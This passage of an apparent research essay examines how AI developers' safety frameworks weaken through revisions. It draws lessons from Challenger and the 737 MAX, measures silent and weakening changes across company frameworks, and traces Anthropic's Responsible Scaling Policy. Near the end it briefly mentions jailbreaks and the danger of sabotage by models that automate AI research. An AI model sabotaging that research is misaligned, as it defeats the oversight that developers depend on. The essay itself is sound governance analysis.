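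Headquarters saw only part of this. Early in 1985 an 18-page analysis of the O-rings was cut to a one-page chart as it moved up the management chain, and the chart left out the warning about cold. The launch constraint never came up in the top-level reviews. But poor communication explains only some of what went wrong, because in August 1985 headquarters received a full history of the erosion, and the commission judged that history detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

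Not everyone had come to regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". A colleague, Robert Ebeling, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and later told the commission that he had wanted to stop shipping motors, but had not said so to the right people. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the rings. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, company executives and Marshall's managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

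### Boeing, its regulator and MCAS

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner's design meets its safety standards. The law lets the agency delegate part of this work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, and the agency has done so for more than fifty years. In 2005 it set up a scheme for delegating to whole organisations. Companies were meant to check familiar, low-risk designs while the agency concentrated on new and critical ones.

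The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, shows how much of the aircraft's certification the FAA delegated to Boeing. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 42 employees for the company's 1,500 representatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

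Meanwhile Boeing was changing one of the systems under review, software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing had added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which altered its handling. At first MCAS worked only at high speeds, in situations that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let it act at lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow.

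Boeing's staff had reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, since the company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 a group of employees noted that stressing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan. In 2016, about three hours after managers approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

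The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, then certified the aircraft that March. The transport department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted documents showing MCAS's increased power to lower the nose, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but the certification engineers and the people who set training requirements told the inspector general they had not known, Courthouse News reported.

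Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than twenty times. The FAA's engineers reviewed the system in detail only after this crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020), and Boeing began to redesign the software while the aircraft kept flying. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths on the two flights to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after regulators elsewhere had done so.

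How much of this was concealment is disputed. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly identified MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee's staff conceded that they could not easily tell deliberate deception from poor judgement. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In a statement that AJOT published, two of their leaders said that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it now had to re-examine. The inspector general reached a similar view in 2021. According to HSToday's summary, Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but gaps in the agency's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

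If so, the case is more troubling for anyone who relies on formal compliance, because it shows that protection could weaken without any change in the safety standards. The FAA delegated more of the checking, and Boeing altered the system while some of the people responsible for approving it still had the earlier version in mind. Protection could weaken in a similar way if an AI developer evaluated a model and then gave it new tools or more autonomy before release.

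### Additions that strengthened Social Security

Small steps can also strengthen a protection. The US Social Security Act of 1935 promised old-age pensions to workers in commerce and industry, but left out farm workers, domestic workers and the self-employed. Congress added benefits for wives, widows and children in 1939, brought in most of the excluded workers during the 1950s, and added disability insurance in 1956. In 1972 it tied pensions to inflation, so that they would not slowly lose value as the minimum wage does.

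Some revisions scaled the programme back. The 1972 formula overcompensated for inflation, and Congress corrected it in 1977. In 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out, Congress raised the retirement age for future pensioners and began taxing some benefits. These changes kept the programme able to pay, but they would count as losses in a simple tally of stronger and weaker clauses.

Who gained from each step explains the difference between Social Security and the banking case better than openness does, since Congress voted publicly and the Board also acted in public. As Social Security expanded, more people had a reason to defend it. In the banking case, each increase in the revenue limit gave banks a larger business that they wanted to extend further, and in 1996 several of them asked for a limit of 49%.

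Safety frameworks look more like the banking case in this respect. A developer benefits immediately from a looser rule, while the people a strict rule protects are scattered and mostly unaware of it. A new safeguard is more likely to last if it gives particular groups, such as a testing team with a budget or customers who rely on the test results, a reason to defend it.

### From disasters to AI developers

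*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the same organisational dynamics that preceded the *Challenger* disaster and the 737 MAX crashes. Its third case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had grown used to working around small faults. The paper identifies four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

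Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. At NASA, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same shift at AI companies, which are under pressure from competition with one another and from rivalry between the United States and China. False assurance arises when a developer releases a model without incident and takes this as proof that both the model and its tests were sound. The developer then applies a lower standard of caution to the next, more capable model.

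Structural secrecy occurs when a safety team's findings don't reach the people who decide on a release, or reach them but can't change the decision. Barkett and colleagues think the erosion of oversight may be the most advanced of the four. Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft, and the expertise needed to check those frameworks builds up inside the same companies. All this can happen while everyone follows the rules, so a company could complete every step in its framework and still be heading for an accident.

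The O-ring case fits this account well, because engineers saw damage on flight after flight and the shuttle kept coming back. MCAS fits less well. It had been in airline service for only seventeen months before the first crash, and Boeing's staff had planned how to present it to avoid scrutiny, which looks more like calculation than a gradual loss of alarm. The FAA's trust in Boeing, however, had become normal. Barkett and colleagues also mention that FAA managers overruled their own engineers, but the committee's examples concern a rudder cable and lightning protection, not MCAS.

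A more serious problem is that studying only disasters cannot show how often these conditions lead to disaster. NASA's managers made a similar mistake the night before the Challenger launch, when they compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. Someone who studies only failed organisations may likewise find pressure, secrecy and weak oversight in every one, without learning whether successful organisations have less of them.

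Aviation itself gives reason for doubt, because extensive delegation evidently coexisted with excellent safety for years. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, and according to a Senate Commerce Committee report, 2017 was the safest year on record for aviation worldwide. The House committee's staff thought this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. That may be true, but a good record is not a warning sign by itself.

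Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They chose their cases because the records were good, to show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure", and describe their contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, including oil and gas and healthcare. But if the process is that common, most organisations that undergo it must avoid catastrophe, at least for long periods. This would offer limited reassurance about AI, because safety frameworks address dangers in which one failure could kill far more people than a plane crash.

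They also acknowledge that AI differs from the older industries. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal. AI companies also employ people whose job is to worry about such failures, and discuss the risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did. This may not be enough, because NASA and Thiokol also had people who saw the danger of the O-rings.

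Barkett and colleagues accept that the record of revisions to safety frameworks is consistent with both honest learning and normalization. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether revisions follow new information about safety or competitive events, and whether competitor clauses become more entrenched over time.

The banking case shows that this test can be hard to apply. The Federal Reserve raised its limit to 25% after nine years of supervision and gave detailed evidence that the old limit measured the wrong thing. But it also said the change would help banks compete at home and abroad, and most of the industry, which stood to profit, had asked for it.

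## Measurements of what changes when safety frameworks are revised

Safety frameworks are much newer than the rules on banks or aircraft, but companies have already revised them often enough for outsiders to count the changes. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, a dashboard where the nonprofit logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The log helps people find individual cases, but it doesn't measure how often companies fail to mention a change. Zhu tried to measure this by comparing successive versions of the frameworks with what the companies said they had changed.

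### How Zhu compared the versions

The collection contains 43 framework files from twelve developers. Nine of the files are replacements that a company uploaded under an existing version label, mostly to fix typography or links, although Meta's replacement narrowed the range of models its framework covers. Seven developers have published more than one labelled version, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full, matching each earlier commitment to its counterpart in the later version and then looking for new commitments.

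This produced 710 commitment instances, each with one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means the commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

A change counts as material if it meets at least one of six criteria. Suppose, for example, that a developer has written, "We will have outside experts test every new model before release, publish the results, and hold back any model that fails."

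| What changes | Example of a weaker version |
|---|---|
| Scope | "every new model" becomes "every flagship model" |
| Trigger | "before release" becomes "within three months of release" |
| Actor | "outside experts" becomes "our own staff" |
| Strength | "will" becomes "may" |
| Disclosure | "publish the results" becomes "publish a summary" |
| Consequence | "hold back" becomes "add safeguards to" |

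Rewording a commitment does not count as a material change if the commitment keeps the same force. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the company had promised to cover everything it named, but not if the list begins with "for example".

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, Zhu coded the change as announced. If the company named the commitment or its general subject but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. In its changelog, for instance, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that it now plans to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. A change was silent if the account did not identify even its subject. A fourth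 code covers revisions for which the company published no account.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu calculated two rates for each revision, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the first version of its framework, the "Beta" version, with version 2 in April 2025. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. For the partly announced changes, OpenAI's account told readers where to look but not what had changed. The share of changes left unannounced is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 57%, if the partly announced changes are included (the strict rate), and 10 ÷ 42, or 24%, if they are not (the lenient rate).

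The table gives the rates for every revision that Zhu traced. The last column leaves out new commitments and shows how many of the remaining material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
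| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |

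Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies clearly announced 36% of the 392 material changes. For roughly another third, they mentioned the subject but left readers to work out the change. Silent changes number 252 (64%) on the strict reading, which includes this middle group, and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading, which excludes it.

These percentages depend on what counts as one change. If a company rewrites a section containing five commitments and describes the rewrite in one sentence, all five could lack a clear announcement. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, treating a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The section rates are more useful for deciding which parts of the document to reread, but the original rates are more relevant to someone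 who relies on a particular commitment, such as an outside tester promised access to new models.

The headline rate also leaves out the best and worst forms of disclosure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise to about 71%. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, which have a rate of zero by definition because a redline shows every edit.

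Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history alone would have left two of them unclear. But a redline marks important edits and punctuation fixes the same way, and for two of the five changes Anthropic did not state publicly whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

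Zhu expected the type of account to matter more than it did. The strict rate was 70% for narrative accounts, such as blog posts, and 61% for itemised ones. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions narrative and five itemised. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13% of these arrangements, so the data do not establish a difference. The gap had looked more convincing in an earlier round of coding, but that result did not hold up on rechecking.

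Longer accounts did not reliably disclose more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet two-thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 used 358 words and had the lowest rate of silent changes on that reading. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length, and the strict rate did tend to be lower when companies listed more items. But eight revisions are too few for a precise estimate, and the relationship almost disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be covered.

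The rates did not improve after January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law. It also requires companies only to explain why they changed a framework, not to provide the list of every change that Zhu proposes.

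### Weakening and strengthening

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. Their share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out, so the pattern does not come from a single company.

However, the 75% weakening share leaves out 173 new commitments, of which Meta added 57 and Anthropic's version 3.0 added 26. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48%. That would overstate the strengthening, since some new commitments may be trivial or may partly replace stricter ones that the same revision removed. But leaving them out may make a revision like Meta's look less protective than it is. The rule for mixed changes also raises the share slightly. Excluding the 54 changes that were stricter in one respect and looser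 in another lowers it to 70%.

The count also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's change to discussing its framework less often counts as much as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause unilaterally. If a framework lost ten minor commitments and gained one that mattered more than all of them, this method would record a large weakening, and in the reverse case it would record a large strengthening.

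Companies were less clear about weakening their safety frameworks than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the direction of the change made no difference.

That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because it treats all the changes as independent. A company writes one account for dozens of changes, so a single careless or evasive author can affect many of them. Zhu gives this as the reason for not relying on the same test when comparing narrative and itemised accounts. Zhu also checked each revision separately and found a gap in the same direction in seven of the eight. But the gap was only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and four of the eight revisions contained four strengthenings or fewer.

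Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap. In its two revisions, it clearly announced 11 of 17 strengthenings but none of the 23 weakenings. Without those two revisions, Zhu's counts give strict rates of 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, which narrows the gap from eighteen points to about six.

On the lenient reading, the difference nearly disappears. Companies failed to mention even the subject of 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Most of the difference comes from partly announced changes, which make up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. In the partly announced weakenings, companies named the subject without making clear that the commitment had become looser. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels after removing a numerical benchmark from one of them.

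### How reliable the coding is

An agent running on Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45 of them and making one change. Three new runs of the same model produced codes that differed from these on a total of 249 rows. Zhu re-examined all 249, had new instances of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining differences.

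Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both models closely matched the final codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment (0.92 for both). They matched much less on whether the company had announced the change. Their scores there were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 minimum that Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions.

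Most of these disagreements were about whether the company had announced a change or only partly announced it, and they had a modest effect on the totals. In the sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under the final codes. The distinction between partly announced and silent changes had a larger effect during the earlier rechecking. When Zhu moved dozens of changes between those two categories, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague changelog.

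No human other than Zhu coded the data. The models may make the same mistakes as one another, and they all followed a codebook written by Zhu, whose hypothesis was being tested. Using Claude to judge Anthropic is also an obvious conflict of interest, and Anthropic's two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the main rates. The results show no sign of favouritism, since the final codes classify 88% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments as weakenings, compared with 67% for the other companies. But only independent human coders could show whether 88% is correct. Zhu has released the texts, codes and instructions so that others can check.

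Even if every code is correct, the study cannot show whether 64% is unusually high or just what happens when people summarise a long document, because it has no comparison group. Nobody has applied the same method to, say, banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals. The method also compares only texts, so it cannot detect changes in practice.

### Scores at a single moment

Most other assessments grade a framework as it stands on one date. The most detailed is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (it did not mention the practice) to 100% (it met the highest possible standard).

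Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored the median of 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it harder to argue that the low scores merely reflect what is possible in a young field, although it does not show that companies keep the commitments that earned the points.

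The scores measure how strong a framework is at one point in time, while Zhu measures whether revisions strengthen or weaken it, so a company can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Anthropic had the highest score, but 93% of the changes that version 3.0 made to its existing commitments weakened them. Cohere had the lowest score and has not revised its framework. A ranking based only on weakening would favor companies that never promised much, because they have less to take back. A high score may also describe a framework that is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

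Scoring frameworks repeatedly could show how they change over time. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also took account of model cards and research papers, so a difference between those scores and later ones may reflect the change in scope. But xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could compare the versions directly. Both companies lost points on some criteria, xAI mainly for outside testing and Google DeepMind partly for checking whether its safeguards still worked. Zhu also found more weakening than strengthening in those revisions, but the two findings are not fully independent because Zhu used some of Stelling and colleagues' examples to calibrate the coding.

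The Future of Life Institute has published more recent grades, based on evidence up to June 2026. It used SaferAI's indicators but left the grading to a panel of outside experts. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Meta's overall grade, which also covers matters such as testing and whistleblowing, rose from D to D+. Yet the institute also lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. A company's grade can therefore improve even when it has weakened or abandoned a commitment that many people would consider the most important.

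### Which theory the data favour

Zhu sees evidence of both structural secrecy and decoupling. Many changes were only partly announced, which fits structural secrecy because people who describe a revision theme by theme can overlook individual commitments that changed. Weakenings were more often left unannounced, which fits decoupling. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

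The case for structural secrecy looks stronger than the case for decoupling. Companies left weakenings and strengthenings entirely unmentioned at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if the omissions came from inattention. The evidence for decoupling comes from how companies worded the changes they did mention, and much of it is from Google DeepMind. That evidence is enough to take decoupling seriously at that company, but not to call it the general pattern.

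A company that is honestly learning would be expected to explain what it loosened, and Anthropic did so for the central change in version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's main justification for giving up its promise to pause on its own was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. But 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of them removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, a change with no obvious connection to competition.

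The data are less helpful on the four types of gradual change. Like a redline, this method cannot detect conversion or drift. It could detect layering, but the codes record whether a commitment became weaker, not how. Of the 187 weakenings in the eight revisions with an account, 148 left a weaker version of the commitment in the framework, 31 removed the commitment, and eight relocated it. Outright deletion was uncommon, but the weaker versions may include both layering, where a company added an exception to the old sentence, and rewriting of the sentence itself, which does not count as layering.

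Some of the changes are clearly layering. OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and Google DeepMind made a similar change. Zhu coded both as weakenings rather than additions because they alter what an existing commitment requires. So the 173 additions are not a count of layering, and many may be new promises. To count layering, someone would have to reread the texts and record whether each old sentence survived and whether a new clause changed when it applied.

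The size of the revisions also fits poorly with a theory of gradual change. Of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, only nine reached version 3.0 without a material change. Nine of the 41 commitments in OpenAI's first framework likewise survived without a material change. These revisions look more like displacement, even though both companies kept the name of the policy. Together with Anthropic's version 2.0, they account for 133 of the 230 weakenings. Much of the measured weakening thus happened in a few large rewrites that the companies publicised. A reader who followed the news would have heard about the main changes but could easily have missed the dozens of smaller ones.

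## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version by version

Anthropic has revised its safety framework more often than any other developer and keeps every version online, so readers can follow a promise from one version to the next. The three promises that matter most here are to pause if safety measures fall behind, to keep to the rules whatever rivals do, and to protect model weights from theft. As of mid-November 2026, the latest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

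The table lists the main changes since version 1.0 (September 2023). Much of it comes from the changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Main tightening | Main loosening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; the company must show that a model is below a threshold | Interim measures as an alternative to full safeguards; fewer fixed tests; a wider competitor clause |
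| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No more promise to define each safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | No unilateral promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None of substance | Rules out a stricter reading of the AI research threshold |
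| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: revised rules on novel weapons and on updates between reports | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public reports must show where the company removed material | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full reports |

### The promise to pause

Version 1.0 set out fixed steps for pausing training. Anthropic would test its models every three months and whenever "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them well before it became dangerous. If a model failed and the security for the next level wasn't ready, staff had to stop training and study the result.

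After a pause, Anthropic could resume in one of two ways. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it had to write a better one and put the change through the policy's update process, which required the board's approval. If the danger was real, it had to define the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

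Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made stopping less likely by letting the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve "interim measures" when a model needed level 3 safeguards that the company could not yet provide. These measures had to give the same assurance as the level 3 standard but could be faster or simpler to set up. Examples included blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, and keeping the weights on an isolated network. The two executives had to share their plan with the board and the trust but did not need either body's consent.

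If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It expected this to happen rarely.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the policy seemed to let a company deploy a model more or less indefinitely on interim measures. The policy did not cover what would happen if the full standard turned out to be unworkable. The commenter thought this slightly worse than the rule in version 1.0, under which Anthropic would stop offering a deployed model to new customers if it proved more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic could correctly reply that an interim measure giving the same assurance as the full standard is just as safe, but the two executives who wanted to keep a model in service would also decide whether it gave the same assurance.

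Version 2.0 still contained a firm commitment to pause training. If a new model in training became as capable as one that already needed level 3 security, Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", with no interim alternative. The company could therefore keep using a model under interim measures, but could not train a stronger one until it had implemented the standard.

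This is a clear case of layering. The pause stayed in the policy, but the new option beside it meant the company would pause less often.

Version 2.0 also changed how the company decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 1.0, a model met the threshold for autonomy if it passed half of a set of tasks, and changing the tests required changing the policy. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a written argument about each model's abilities, which the same two executives would judge. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to favor frequent testing over better testing.

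These changes gave executives more discretion and took a decision away from the board. On Mahoney and Thelen's account, that should make conversion easier. But version 2.0 also required staff to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they could show it was safely below. This mattered later, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to models whose test results were ambiguous. A fixed score would have been harder to reinterpret, but it could also have let through a dangerous model that happened to fail the listed tasks.

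Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause regardless of what others do. A conditional promise remains in an appendix, which in version 3.4 applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
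- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These two situations leave out a close race in which some rivals are careless, or in which nobody can tell how careful they are. The policy requires no delay in that case, which worries people most. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

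After readers raised questions, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require a pause. Any company may stop work when it likes, so this addition neither adds nor removes a duty, and none of the four types of change describes it well.

The policy's text does not determine how Anthropic will behave. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent measures as voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

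### What rivals' behaviour excuses

Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its rules in response to someone else's conduct only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The company would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

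In a footnote, Anthropic said it measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It said that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

Version 2.0 replaced the emergency clause with a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike the emergency clause, the new exception did not require the rival to be a rogue state, catastrophe to be imminent, or Anthropic to consult governments before acting.

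This too was layering, since the required safeguards stayed in the text and the exception was in a footnote. The change was also easy to miss. The changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven changes as the most notable, and includes neither the new competitor clause nor the interim measures, although the policy's executive summary did mention reducing "interim risk".

In version 3.0, the behaviour of rivals became the main reason for the policy's structure. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever happens and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

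Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It removed the obligation to which version 2.0 had made an exception, though it could have kept both and waited to see whether the exception's conditions came about.

Some safeguards grew stronger at this point. The company must now publish a report if it judges that AI systems such as its own pose a high risk, but justifies continuing partly on the grounds that rivals pose the same risk anyway. The report must cover what the company knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trust, which was previously only consulted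 on changes to the policy, can therefore veto the use of this argument.

The three versions fit Hacker's suggestion that layering can prepare the way for open removal. In 2023, Anthropic rejected the argument that rivals' dangerous models could excuse its own. In 2024 it accepted the argument as an exception, in a footnote, and in 2026 it built the policy around it. However, the footnote may not have influenced the 2026 rewrite. Competition had intensified and regulation had become less likely, which could have led Anthropic to adopt the same policy even if version 1.0 had still been in force.

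### Who might steal a model

Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard in stages. In version 1.0, it promised security that would make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and impossible for states "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by compromising an employee. In the changelog, Anthropic described this as a clarification of which attackers the standard covered.

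Version 2.0 was more demanding in other ways. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security or related work, and planned for independent experts to test its defences. It also listed its own employees among the people it had to guard against, though a footnote made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Version 2.2 widened that exception on 14 May 2025 to cover all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards and released Claude Opus 4 under them.

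Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The timing is the strongest part of this criticism. If a company defines a standard years ahead, then narrows it in the week before it applies, outsiders have little reason to believe that the standard shaped the company's preparations.

Anthropic gave a reason in its changelog. The main danger at level 3 is that a model helps many people who have basic training make biological or chemical weapons. They would need access to the model without its safeguards, and the company thought they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them would not affect the risk much. For models that automate AI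 research, it thought the danger came mostly from sabotage by the models themselves.

This explanation may well be right, but it doesn't refer to any discovery made that spring, and the company could have written the same thing in October 2024. The first part of the argument also applies to theft by outsiders, yet Anthropic kept its protections against them. The company could defend the narrower standard, but its explanation doesn't show why it adopted the standard when it did.

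Anthropic disclosed the change in a redline and a changelog entry, and called it a "minor revision". It is an unusually neat example of layering because the revision amended only a footnote, and that footnote excludes the employees most able to steal a model.

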